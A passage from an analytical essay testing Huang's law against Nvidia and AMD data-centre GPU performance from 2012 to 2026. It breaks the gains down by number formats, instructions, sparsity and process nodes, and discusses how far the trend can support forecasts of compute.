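| H100 | September 2022 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
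| B200 | March 2024 | 14 | 3.8 | 16 | 7.2 |
| B300 | August 2025 | 38 | 6.2 | 11 to 22 | 7.2 to 8.0 |
| Rubin | November 2026 | 90 | 9.5 | 40 | 12.8 |

(The B300's advertised 4-bit peak without sparsity is 14,000 teraFLOPS, or 11 times the A100's figure. Sparsity can at most double it.)

The one-year version fails even on Nvidia's most favourable figures. The H100 was behind schedule. The B200, helped by a 4-bit format, caught up only if it is dated to its announcement in March 2024. Its 16-fold gain over the A100 is four doublings, so it had to arrive by May 2024. Epoch AI dates the H100 to six months after its announcement, and the same delay would put the B200 in September 2024, when yearly doubling would have meant a 20-fold gain. Rubin's peak of 50,000 teraFLOPS is 40 times the A100's charted speed, less than half the gain the law predicts. Over the whole period, performance grew by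 a factor of 1.76 a year.

The two-year version fits the data better. In both records, each new GPU exceeded the required performance on its release date. At 16 bits, however, whether GPUs meet the requirement in November 2026 depends on Rubin. The B300 is at most 8 times as fast as the A100, short of the required 9.5 times. Rubin is 12.8 times as fast, a gain of 48% a year, or a doubling about every 1.8 years.

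That average includes a long pause. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia announced a server in June 2024 whose Blackwell GPUs each reached 2,500 teraFLOPS at 16 bits. Epoch AI gives the same figure for the B300, released more than a year later. The B300's improvements were in 4-bit arithmetic and memory.

Progress since 2020 has been faster in narrower number formats. Without sparsity, the A100 could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Rubin can do 17,500 trillion. At 4 bits, the speed rose from 1,248 trillion to 35,000 trillion. Both are 28-fold gains, or 67% a year, although the A100's formats are integer and Rubin's are floating-point. A 28-fold gain easily satisfies the two-year version of the law but is only about a third of what the one-year version predicts.

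Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each contain two pieces of silicon, so counting pieces rather than GPUs changes the result again. Per piece, Rubin's 16-bit gain over the A100 is 6.4-fold, or 33% a year, and the two-year version of the law fails. The right way to count depends on the purpose, because programmers can use the two pieces as a single GPU but Nvidia has to pay for both.

Energy efficiency has also grown more slowly than its long-run trend. The A100 drew 400 watts and the B300 draws 1,100. At 16-bit precision, speed per watt rose from 0.78 to about 2.05 teraFLOPS, or 20% a year, compared with 55% a year over the full record of Nvidia's top GPUs.

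GPU speed grew faster before the law was defined than afterwards. From the K20X of November 2012, measured in FP32, to the A100, measured in FP16 without sparsity, speed rose 79-fold, or 79% a year. If that rate had continued from 2020, Rubin would be 44 times as fast as the A100 rather than 12.8 times. Mims's version of the law still held after the slowdown because he had set its threshold well below the growth shown by his evidence, a margin that Nvidia's forecast lacked.

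Mims's definition was not limited to Nvidia, and other companies' chips support it. Google's second TPU, released in 2017, ran at 45 teraFLOPS in a 16-bit format, and the sixth generation reached 920 in 2024, an increase of 54% a year. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, improved even faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's best data-centre GPU was a fifth as fast as Nvidia's in 16-bit calculations in 2017 and 12% faster by 2025. AMD's speed therefore rose about 100-fold in eight years, while Nvidia's rose 18-fold.

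Much of AMD's growth was catching up, since it added its equivalent of Tensor Cores in 2020, three years after Nvidia. Still, AMD's growth shows that the trend does not depend on one company's talents. In 2025, Nvidia was still about seven times as fast as AMD in FP32, and AMD was 63 times as fast as Nvidia in FP64, so the two companies have made very different choices about which customers to serve.

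### Hruska's ten-year test

In September 2020, Hruska called Huang's law premature. He put its age at "all of 3-4 years", or eight years if counted from Nvidia's 2012 figures. He said that either the law would still hold in 2030 or "it never existed in the first place", as quoted in The Chip Letter.

Critics who called Huang's law premature were right about the one-year version. Nvidia based that forecast on a chart of six GPUs from one period of rapid redesign, and it was far off within six years. The criticism has not held up for the two-year version, which leading AI chips have met so far, although only narrowly for 16-bit performance.

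Hruska's either-or is harder to defend, because a regularity can be real and then end. Dennard scaling, for example, was real even though it failed around 2006. If AI chips stopped improving in 2029, their improvement from 2012 to 2028 would still need an explanation. Waiting until 2030 is a useful test of whether the trend lasts, but not of whether there was a trend in 2020.

The one-year version of the law is much harder to meet than the two-year version. Counting from the A100, the two-year version requires a 32-fold gain by May 2030, to about 10,000 teraFLOPS in FP16 without sparsity. Rubin's preliminary figure is 4,000, so speed would have to grow by about 30% a year for the remaining three and a half years. The one-year version requires a 1,024-fold gain by the same date. Even with Nvidia's own choice of formats, that is about 1.28 million teraFLOPS, 26 times Rubin's peak, and speed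 would have to multiply by 2.5 every year.

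## Which gains can be repeated and which cannot

Most of the thousandfold gain that Nvidia reports for 2012 to 2022 came from sources that its engineers have largely used up. Dally splits the gain into four factors: 16 from number formats, 12.5 from complex instructions, 2.5 from new process nodes and 2 from structured sparsity. Of these, only process nodes have improved steadily for decades, and they added less than 10% a year to performance.

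### One-time and repeatable gains

A one-time gain comes from a source that can contribute only a limited amount in total. A repeatable gain comes from a source that has kept improving performance over many generations of chips and would not reach any limit within a few more steps like the past ones.

Shorter number formats are a one-time gain, though they can look repeatable because Nvidia introduced them in steps. They improved its headline speeds in 2016, when the company moved from 32 bits to 16, again in 2018 with 8 bits, and again in 2024 with 4. A designer who starts at 32 bits can halve the number of bits only five times before reaching 1, and Nvidia has already done so three times. The "cleverness" in Moore's 1975 breakdown was a similar gain, since better layouts had helped for 16 years before the wasted space on the chip ran out.

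Process nodes must also reach a limit, because nobody can build a transistor smaller than an atom. Every gain in computing has some limit, so whether a gain counts as repeatable depends on how far away its limit is. The Chip Letter points out that people have long predicted the end of Moore's law, while researchers kept finding ways to extend it. Process nodes therefore count as repeatable, although a repeatable gain can be small and can shrink.

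### Dally's breakdown, before and after Blackwell

Dally (2024) updated the breakdown in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, presented to a workshop on the energy use of data centres. The new version adds the B200 and raises the total gain to about 5,000-fold in twelve years. Counting doublings makes the factors easier to compare.

| Source | Gain, 2012–2022 | Doublings | Gain, 2012–2024 | Doublings |
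|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 4.0 | 32 | 5.0 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Process nodes | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | | | 2 | 1.0 |
| All together | 1,000 | 10.0 | 4,800 | 12.2 |

The two versions differ by the step from the H100 to the B200. Number formats doubled the speed, a second piece of silicon doubled it again, and the new process node added 20%. By Dally's figures, complex instructions and sparsity, two of the four original sources, had supplied almost half of the first ten doublings but had stopped contributing by 2024.

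The factors are estimates, and there is no unique way to divide a gain between sources that work together. They are still good enough to show roughly how much more each source can contribute.

### Number formats: the mechanism and the floor

In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers therefore has to combine 64 pairs of bits, and a 4-bit circuit only 16, so halving the number of bits cuts the work by a factor of four. Dally lists an energy of 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit integer multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, in an older 45 nm process. With a quarter of the bits, the energy falls by a factor of 15.5, close to the expected 16.

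Other work shrinks more slowly as the number of bits falls. Adding two numbers, or moving them between memory and the arithmetic units, takes work in proportion to the number of bits. Halving the bits therefore cuts the total work by a factor of between two and four. A chip limited by heat or silicon area can then do at least twice as many operations.

Dally's factor of 16 for the move from 32 bits to 8 requires a fourfold gain from each halving. Datasheets usually show only a doubling. The B200's peak, for example, rises from 10 petaFLOPS in FP8 to 20 in FP4. If each halving only doubled performance, number formats would explain a factor of 4 rather than 16, and the other sources would have to explain the rest. In a lecture in Singapore in May 2026, transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said the step from 8 bits to 4 had saved almost another factor of four. But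 the breakdown includes only a factor of two for that step, which matches the B200's specification.

Two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. If each doubles the speed, number formats can contribute at most another factor of four. If the full quadratic saving applied, the limit would be 16, but that is unlikely because part of the energy goes into moving data. The memory saving would be smaller. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. A 1-bit format with the same scale factors would take up 1.5 bits per number, reducing memory use by a factor of three.

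One bit is the floor because a number with fewer bits could not distinguish two values, but Dally disputes that this is a hard limit. In the Singapore lecture he mentioned arithmetic coding, a compression method that can store symbols in less than one bit each on average when some values are much more common than others. If 95% of a network's weights are zero, for example, recording which ones are not takes about 0.29 bits per weight. This would save memory and the energy of moving data. But the chip would still have to unpack the numbers before multiplying them, and a network made mostly of zeros is really a case of sparsity.

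Nvidia can also speed up a narrow format by giving it more of the chip. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reports that cutting the B300's 64-bit units made room for a gain of over 50% in 4-bit speed. This is also a one-time gain, since Nvidia can remove the same units only once.

### How well 4 bits work

A faster format is useful only if networks still work in it. A 4-bit floating-point number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Multiplying these values by the shared scale factor fits them to the range of the data. If the largest of 16 weights is 0.3, the scale factor is 0.05, because 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. Dividing a weight of 0.12 by 0.05 gives 2.4, which the chip rounds to 2, representing 0.10.

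Low-precision arithmetic is harder to use in training than in inference, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of updates. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters (learned weights) on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). One of its remedies for rounding errors is stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random, with odds that keep the average unchanged. For example, 2.4 is rounded up to 3 in 40% of cases and down to 2 in the rest, so the average is still 2.4.

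The 4-bit model performed nearly as well as an identical model trained in FP8. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, against 62.62%. Its loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. It also did worse on programming, with 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects that gap was partly noise in the tests.

But Nvidia did not train the whole network in 4 bits. It kept 16% of the linear layers, which perform matrix multiplications, in the 16-bit format BF16, because training broke down when all of them used 4 bits. On the GB200, 4-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as FP8, and BF16 runs half as fast as FP8. If all linear layers do equal work, they take 0.84/2 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.74 of the time they would in FP8, so the speedup is about 1.35 instead of the advertised 2. Nvidia expects that an 8-bit format could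 replace BF16 in these layers, which would raise the speedup to about 1.7.

Later work has reduced the loss of accuracy but still needs wider formats. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several training methods and tested the result on two models, each trained on a trillion tokens. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, the final loss was less than 1.2% above that of full BF16 training for one model and less than 0.81% above it for the other. When every layer of the smaller model was in 4 bits, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens, so a short experiment can make a number format look safer than it is. The ranking of methods also did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better early on.

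Researchers still disagree about whether the remaining error matters more or less in larger training runs. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that some of it never goes away. Their simplest example has a single weight, which the network rounds to a whole number before using it. The weight's best value is 1/4, and the loss is the squared distance from 1/4. While the rounded weight is 0, training pushes the stored weight up in small steps. Once it rounds to 1, training pushes it back down three times as hard. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 however long training continues, and the average loss is 3/16, although staying at 0 would give 1/16.

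In a large network, rounding errors from low-precision arithmetic add a constant to the loss, while the errors from limited size and data shrink as developers spend more on training. At some budget, the constant outweighs the savings from faster arithmetic. Kim and colleagues therefore predict that the best format will have more bits as budgets grow. If 4-bit arithmetic ran three times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic 1.8 times as fast, developers should return to 8 bits throughout for training runs above about 5 × 10²² operations.

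This would weaken the case for ever-smaller formats, because the largest customers train far above that level. But the prediction is an extrapolation to about 250 times the compute of the study's largest run, which used about 2 × 10²⁰ operations (0.91 billion parameters and 35.8 billion tokens). *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) finds that the gap between 4-bit and BF16 training shrinks as models grow, though its largest model had only 324 million parameters. The two findings may be compatible, because the gap could shrink but level off above zero.

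Running a finished model in 4 bits avoids these training problems but can still reduce accuracy. In *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, Qin (2026) converted Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to several formats and tested it on 250 school mathematics problems. It solved 60% in BF16, 55% in FP8 and 46% in NVFP4. With 4-bit weights but 16-bit arithmetic, it solved 54%, so much of the loss in NVFP4 seems to come from also rounding the numbers passed between layers.

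Below 4 bits, rounding errors grow quickly. For numbers that follow a bell curve, Qin calculates a relative error of 5.5% with 5-bit integers, 11.7% with 4 bits and 27.4% with 3. Networks can still work with such coarse numbers if developers train them for it. Ternary networks, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, need about 1.58 bits per weight, because encoding three values takes log₂ 3 bits. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which researchers trained ternary models of up to 3.9 billion parameters from scratch. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists a 2026 ternary model with 20 billion.

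However, one study summarized in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* found that models with 2 bits or fewer need more training data before they stop improving, and that training works best when about 90% of the training budget is spent in full precision first. Ternary weights therefore mainly make inference more efficient. They also do not speed up a GPU by themselves. Blackwell's Tensor Cores have no mode narrower than 4 bits, and a mode for ternary weights would reach its full advantage only if the other numbers in each multiplication were also very short. A further halving to 2 bits looks plausible for inference, but there is little evidence yet that large models can be trained mostly in such a format.

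### Complex instructions: a fixed cost spread thinner

Before a GPU can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and load the numbers. Dally puts the energy for this at about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. The arithmetic in a single 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5 picojoules. Nvidia reduced this overhead per calculation by adding instructions that do much more arithmetic at once, up to the matrix multiplications of the Tensor Cores.

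If an instruction does N operations, each of which needs energy m, then

energy per operation = m + 30/N picojoules

As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only m. The table applies this to Dally's figures, which again assume a 45 nm process.

| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Total energy per operation (pJ) | Overhead as a share of the total | Largest gain left |
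|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add, 16-bit | 2 | 1.5 | 15.8 | 95% | 21 times |
| Four multiply-adds, 16-bit | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 83% | 6 times |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 128 | 110 | 1.1 | 21% | 1.27 times |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | | 160 | | 16% | 1.19 times |
| Typical of Nvidia's GPUs in 2026 | | | | 11% | 1.12 times |

(The last column is 1 divided by the share of energy that goes into arithmetic. Dally's slide gives the first two overheads as 2,000% and 500% because it compares them with the arithmetic alone.)

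Going from single multiply-adds to 16-bit matrix multiplications cuts the energy per operation by a factor of about 14, close to the 12.5 in Dally's breakdown. Almost none of this gain can be repeated, because the overhead of current GPUs is only about 11%, according to Dally's Singapore lecture. Removing all of it would make the chip 1.12 times as efficient, which is a sixth of a doubling, compared with the more than three and a half doublings already gained by reducing overhead.

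Larger matrix units also let the chip fetch less data per operation. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but uses only 2n² input numbers, so each number it fetches takes part in n multiplications. Patel and colleagues believe that Nvidia went from 32 × 32 units in Hopper to 64 × 64 in Blackwell, and that Rubin could move to 128 × 128. Each doubling halves the number of fetches per operation, so it saves fewer fetches than the one before. Bigger units are also harder to program, and they make manufacturing defects more costly, because Nvidia can switch off a small faulty unit and still sell the chip.

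Narrower number formats will partly undo the progress in reducing overhead. If a new format halves the energy for arithmetic on a chip with 11% overhead, the arithmetic falls from 89 units of energy to 44.5, while the overhead stays at 11 and rises to 20% of the total. The chip becomes 1.8 times as efficient instead of twice as efficient. Nvidia would need still larger instructions to get the full doubling.

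### Sparsity: a doubling that few customers use

To use structured sparsity, developers usually take a trained network, set the two smallest weights in every group of four to zero, and retrain the network so that the remaining weights compensate for the ones removed. The chip stores only the remaining weights, each with a short label giving its position. It uses the labels to select the matching inputs and skips the rest.

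By 2015, Dally and a colleague had found how to remove most of a network's weights without losing accuracy. It took about five more years to make chips run these smaller networks faster. When the removed weights are scattered at random, the chip wastes time and energy working out which of the remaining numbers belong together, and Dally described several of his early designs as failures. Removing two of every four weights in a fixed pattern solved the hardware problem, but it forces developers to remove weights that they might prefer to keep.

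Sparsity doubles Nvidia's headline speeds, but hardly anyone benefits from it. Patel and colleagues say that "no one uses" it. Qin reports that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two of the most popular open-source tools for running compressed language models, dropped support for the sparsity pattern in 2026 because so few people used it. But AMD and Meta have also built the feature into their chips, according to *SpenseGPT* (2026).

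Qin's experiments explain the lack of interest. A developer who wants more speed can make the network sparse or move to a narrower number format, and the narrower format is usually both faster and more accurate. On an H100, sparse 16-bit layers ran at 74% of the speed of ordinary FP8 layers. Their errors were also 5 to 16 times as large, depending on which part of the network was sparse, because sparsity deletes half of the numbers instead of rounding them all.

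Sparsity becomes more attractive when a chip has no narrower number format. Adding it to FP8 made linear layers 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast on three GPUs. But these scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the 250 mathematics problems show that the network has to be retrained.

| Format | No sparsity | Sparse, not retrained | Sparse, retrained on 1 billion tokens | Sparse, retrained on 13 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
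| FP8 | 55% | 3% | 31% | 63% |
| NVFP4 (Blackwell's pattern) | 46% | 2% | 13% | Not tested |

(The two retrained FP8 models used different data, and the apparent advantage of the last one over the original may be chance.)

With the longer retraining, the sparse FP8 model was about as accurate as the ordinary one and processed prompts 27% faster, which is far from a doubling. Blackwell's 4-bit sparsity is harder to use because its hardware removes weights in pairs, so developers have even less choice about which ones to keep. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) measured a smaller gain on AMD's MI300A, with a median speedup of 1.06, too small to separate from measurement error.

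Chips could double peak speed again by keeping only one in four values, but the damage would grow faster than the speed. For numbers that follow a bell curve, Qin calculates that removing the two smallest of every four discards 13% of the sum of their squares, while removing the three smallest discards about 38%. The loss would be smaller for networks with many weights near zero. Customers have mostly not used the first doubling, so a second would probably raise the speeds listed on datasheets more than it improved AI systems.

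### Process nodes: repeatable but slow

A factor of 2.5 in ten years is 9.6% a year, and Dally's updated factor of 3 in twelve years is the same rate. If nothing else improved, GPU speed would double about every 7.6 years.

From 28 nm to 4 nm, the spacing between neighbouring wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. Dally considers this a more meaningful measure than the node names, which suggest a sevenfold reduction. He called those numbers "a little bit made up". He explained in Singapore that he uses performance per watt to estimate the contribution of the process, so his factor is smaller than the growth in transistor counts, which he does not credit separately.

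The gains are also becoming less even. Patel and colleagues expect Rubin's 3 nm process to fit far more logic into the same area than Blackwell's, but hardly any more on-chip memory. A designer who needs more of both therefore gains less than the increase in logic density. Semiconductor scaling is the only source of gains with a long record, but NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes Dally as saying that Nvidia sees "diminishing returns from semiconductor scaling itself".

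### What the breakdown leaves out

Dally's 2023 account covers the peak speed of a single chip and omits several other ways Nvidia makes its products faster. Chips got bigger until they reached the largest area that the manufacturing equipment can print at once, which is why the B200 has two pieces of silicon. Dally admitted that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by doing this. GPUs also use more power. Over twelve years, speed improved 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, which implies that power rose fourfold. Faster links let customers combine thousands of GPUs, which Dally says increased the computing power behind the largest training runs by a factor of about 2,000. Six months of software tuning made the same H100s 2.5 to 3 times as fast on one set of standard tests. Nvidia can keep adding silicon, power and links for some time, but customers have to pay for these additions, so they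 differ from gains that make the same piece of silicon more productive.

### Hruska's exhaustion argument and Dally's reply

Joel Hruska predicted in 2020 that the easy gains would run out because manufacturers had been "picking low-hanging fruit" (quoted in The Chip Letter). Formats such as FP16 and INT8 let a chip do more work per clock tick, he argued, but there are only so many useful formats, and some kinds of work need the precision. Nvidia has since gained one more doubling by moving to 4 bits, so the easy gains had not quite run out, but he was right about the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues reject Nvidia's figures as a basis for prediction for the same reason. The Chip Letter defends Huang's law against Hruska on other points but agrees with him on this one, and expects the law to be shorter-lived than Moore's.

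Dally agrees that individual sources run out but expects engineers to find others. His 2023 slides list the candidates:

- **Number formats:** logarithmic numbers, separate scale factors for small groups of numbers, better choices of range, cheaper arithmetic and fewer bits.
- **Sparsity:** skipping more than half of the weights, and skipping zeros in the data that flow between layers.
- **Data movement:** ordering calculations so that the chip reads its memory less often.
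- **Circuits:** better memory and communication circuits, and memory stacked on top of the processor.
- **Process:** reducing the electrical charge that each switching step has to move.

Some of the techniques on this list are already in use. Dally said in 2026 that NVFP4 works because of separate scale factors and better choices of range. The second technique cuts off a few extreme values so that the sixteen available steps lie closer together where most of the numbers are. Together, the two techniques make 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. They will help again in future formats, but the B200's speed already includes the gain from the move to 4 bits that they made possible.

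A chip that stores the logarithm of each number can multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms, as a slide rule does, and addition takes much less energy than multiplication. The worst-case rounding error is also lower, at 9% for a 4-bit logarithmic format compared with 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. Adding logarithmic numbers is difficult, but a chip can group the products and convert them only once, at the end of a long sum. Dally concedes that the format has not caught on because floating point is almost as good. The gain in accuracy over floating point is small, so the case for switching depends on the energy saved in multiplication.

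Dally's figures also imply a limit on the savings from better data movement. In an experimental AI chip that Nvidia built, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and nearly all of the rest went into moving data and reading and writing memory. If everything except the arithmetic used no energy, the chip would be 1/0.47, or about 2.1, times as efficient. This is only a rough guide for GPUs, which use energy somewhat differently and could gain more if they have to wait for external memory.

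In 2024 Dally predicted a further tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, without giving a date. The ceilings above allow a rough check. Going from 4 bits to 1 gives a factor of 4 if each halving doubles the speed, keeping one weight in four gives 2, and eliminating the energy used for data movement gives 2.1. Together these give a factor of about 17, or 4.1 doublings, while a tenfold gain requires 3.3. Dally's prediction is therefore possible on paper, but nearly all of these improvements would have to work at once. A more cautious case, with 2-bit numbers, no further sparsity and half the present energy for data movement, gives a factor of only 2.7. More efficient multiplication could raise both estimates.

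An audience member in Singapore doubted that number formats could deliver another decade of similar gains. Dally answered that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that the step after 4 bits would be harder. He still saw "room for a bunch of doublings", and hinted that upcoming GPUs would use numbers with fewer than 4 bits.

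## Whether the trend can support forecasts of compute

People who forecast AI progress need to know how much computing power, or compute, developers will have in five or ten years. Huang's law seems to offer a quick answer, by this argument:

1. The performance of AI chips has grown at a steady rate.
2. Whatever produced that rate will persist.
3. A chip's peak speed translates into computing power that developers can use.
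4. Therefore, anyone can read future compute off the trend.

The first premise is roughly true over long periods, and the second is doubtful. The third leaves out most of what determines the world's total compute.

### Ten years at five growth rates

A small difference in the assumed growth rate produces a large difference in the forecast after ten years of compounding. The table projects the 16-bit peak speed of Nvidia's top GPU, starting from the preliminary figure of 4 petaFLOPS for Rubin.

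| Assumption | Growth a year | Gain in ten years | Peak in 2036 (petaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles every year | 100% | 1,024 | 4,100 |
| MIT trend for FP16 | 62% | 125 | 500 |
| Speed doubles every two years | 41% | 32 | 130 |
| Epoch AI's trend at 16 bits | 36% | 22 | 86 |
| New process nodes only | 9.6% | 2.5 | 10 |

The highest projection is about 400 times the lowest. The MIT and Epoch AI rates both come from careful measurement, yet the projections based on them differ by a factor of almost six. Even within the MIT study, using only the best GPU of each year raises the growth rate to 69% and the ten-year gain to 190 times.

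### How steady growth has been

A line fitted to the logarithm of performance always gives a growth rate, even if the growth came in jumps, as Nvidia's did. Its top GPU became 5.9 times as fast in the year that brought Tensor Cores, then only 2.5 times as fast over the next three years at the same number format. Growth averaged 79% a year from 2012 to 2020 and 48% a year from 2020 to Rubin. Over ten years, the earlier rate would multiply performance by about 340 and the later one by 50, so the choice of period can change a forecast nearly sevenfold.

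*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how far such projections tend to miss. It models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. Fitting a line instead implies that progress returns to the line after a bad year. The random walk suits chips better, because the generation after a disappointing one is not guaranteed to make up the lost ground.

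If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes in the record and τ the number of years ahead, then

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the true average rate. The second comes from having estimated that rate from a limited record, and it grows faster, because a wrong rate does more damage every year. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back. (The error is somewhat larger if K also has to come from the same short record.)

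Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester fibre and Japanese beer. From each possible past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the latest six years of data. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A formula corrected for this fits the data well.

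They also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, measured in natural logarithms. The data contain no GPUs and track costs instead of speeds, so applying this formula to Huang's law gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty. The MIT trend of 62% a year is 0.48 in natural logarithms, which makes K about 0.39. With 18 yearly changes in the record, the ranges below should contain about two-thirds of outcomes.

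| Years ahead | Central projection | Range, basic formula | Range, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.4 | 1.1 to 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.7 | 1.3 to 5.3 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.2 to 30 | 3.1 to 40 |
| 10 | 125 | 27 to 570 | 16 to 960 |

The corrected ten-year range includes a doubling every two years and nearly reaches a doubling every year. Someone who knows only the past trend therefore can't tell which version of Huang's law will describe the next decade. Transistor costs were steadier than the general rule suggests, with a K of 0.24. If GPU performance improves that steadily, the ten-year range narrows to between 35 and 440, which is still too wide for most planning.

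### The case for persistence

The same study gives some support to the second premise. Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond used more years of data, up to the 16 years they could test, as one would expect if growth rates stay much the same. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

There are two reasons for caution. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test this.

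A better argument for persistence is that a series of one-time improvements can produce an exponential trend. Suppose a new idea arrives every 17 months, and each one doubles chip speed once and is then used up. Speed will grow by 62% a year for as long as the ideas keep coming. So even if Nvidia has exhausted its old sources of growth, the trend can continue if the company finds new ones of about the same size at about the same pace.

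Moore's law continued after similar sources of improvement ran out. Engineers used up the gains from cleverer layouts in the 1970s and from Dennard scaling around 2006, but transistor counts kept rising. The Chip Letter calls betting against Moore's law "a losing strategy for decades". One of its readers says that software for linear programming, a method of finding the best way to allocate limited resources, improved even more between 1988 and 2004 than Nvidia's chips have.

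Demand for chips also funds the search for ways to improve them. The Chip Letter describes Moore's law as a cycle in which better chips create a bigger market, which pays for the research and factories that produce better chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues name AI's demand for computing as the main driver of GPU progress, and cite estimates that this demand doubles every 6 to 10 months. Investors valued Nvidia at $4.5 trillion in early 2026, so the company can afford to try many ideas at once.

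Data on demand may not make forecasts much more accurate. Under Wright's law, costs fall with the total number of units ever produced, whereas under the generalized Moore's law they fall with time. If sales drove progress strongly, forecasts based on production should be much more accurate than forecasts based on time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found them only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. This doesn't prove that demand is unimportant, because production often grows steadily over time, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart. Still, it means booming GPU sales are weak evidence that progress will continue at its past rate.

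The history of Moore's law is also a reason for caution. Its doubling time went from one year to about two when designers ran out of cleverer layouts, and growth in CPU performance slowed even more after 2006. Progress continued in both cases, but a lower rate makes a large difference over ten years.

### The accelerator wall

The main argument against persistence is that there may be only so many ways to fit a chip to its task. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much accelerators, chips specialized for one kind of work, owed to better design and how much to better transistors. They collected the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and built a model of what a chip's physical properties should deliver. The model uses the process node, the chip's area or transistor count, its clock speed and its power limit. They then defined

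specialization return = measured gain ÷ gain expected from the physical chip

Suppose a new chip is eight times as fast as an old one, and the model predicts a fourfold speedup from more and better transistors. The remaining factor of two is the specialization return, which is credited to the chip's designers.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated the remaining gains by plotting the best chips' performance against their physical capability. They extended the plot to the largest practical chip at 5 nm, which they took to be the last process node. They used a straight line for one estimate and a flattening logarithmic curve for the other.

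| Chips and task | Gain in speed so far | Specialization return | Projected further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding chips | 64 | Below 1 for the best chips | 3 to 130 |
| GPUs drawing video games | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5 |
| Reprogrammable chips running neural networks | 9 to 24 | Up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4 |
| Bitcoin-mining chips (speed per area) | About 600 | About 2 | 2 to 20 |

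In three of the four cases, nearly all of the improvement came from the transistors. Bitcoin mining is the clearest example. The best mining chips were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as an ordinary CPU, but most of the design gain came from first building chips specifically for mining. After that, designers had little left to improve, because mining repeats one fixed calculation.

GPU graphics followed a similar pattern over a longer period. Each time manufacturers moved to a new process node, the first designs made worse use of their transistors than the last designs on the old node. Later designs recovered, but Nvidia's Pascal GPUs at 16 nm had about the same specialization return as its Tesla GPUs at 65 nm.

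These results don't establish a limit for Huang's law. In the study, the GPUs were rendering games, and the chips running neural networks were field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after purchase. The data for those arrays covered only four years. The assumption about 5 nm has also failed, since Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3 nm process.

The underlying argument is stronger than the projections. A fixed calculation on a fixed number of transistors has some best possible design, and each improvement brings engineers closer to it. Matrix multiplication is simple and highly parallel, which makes it easy to speed up at first but hard to keep speeding up. Nvidia's record is consistent with this, since 16-bit speed per transistor rose by only about 16% a year between the V100 and the H100.

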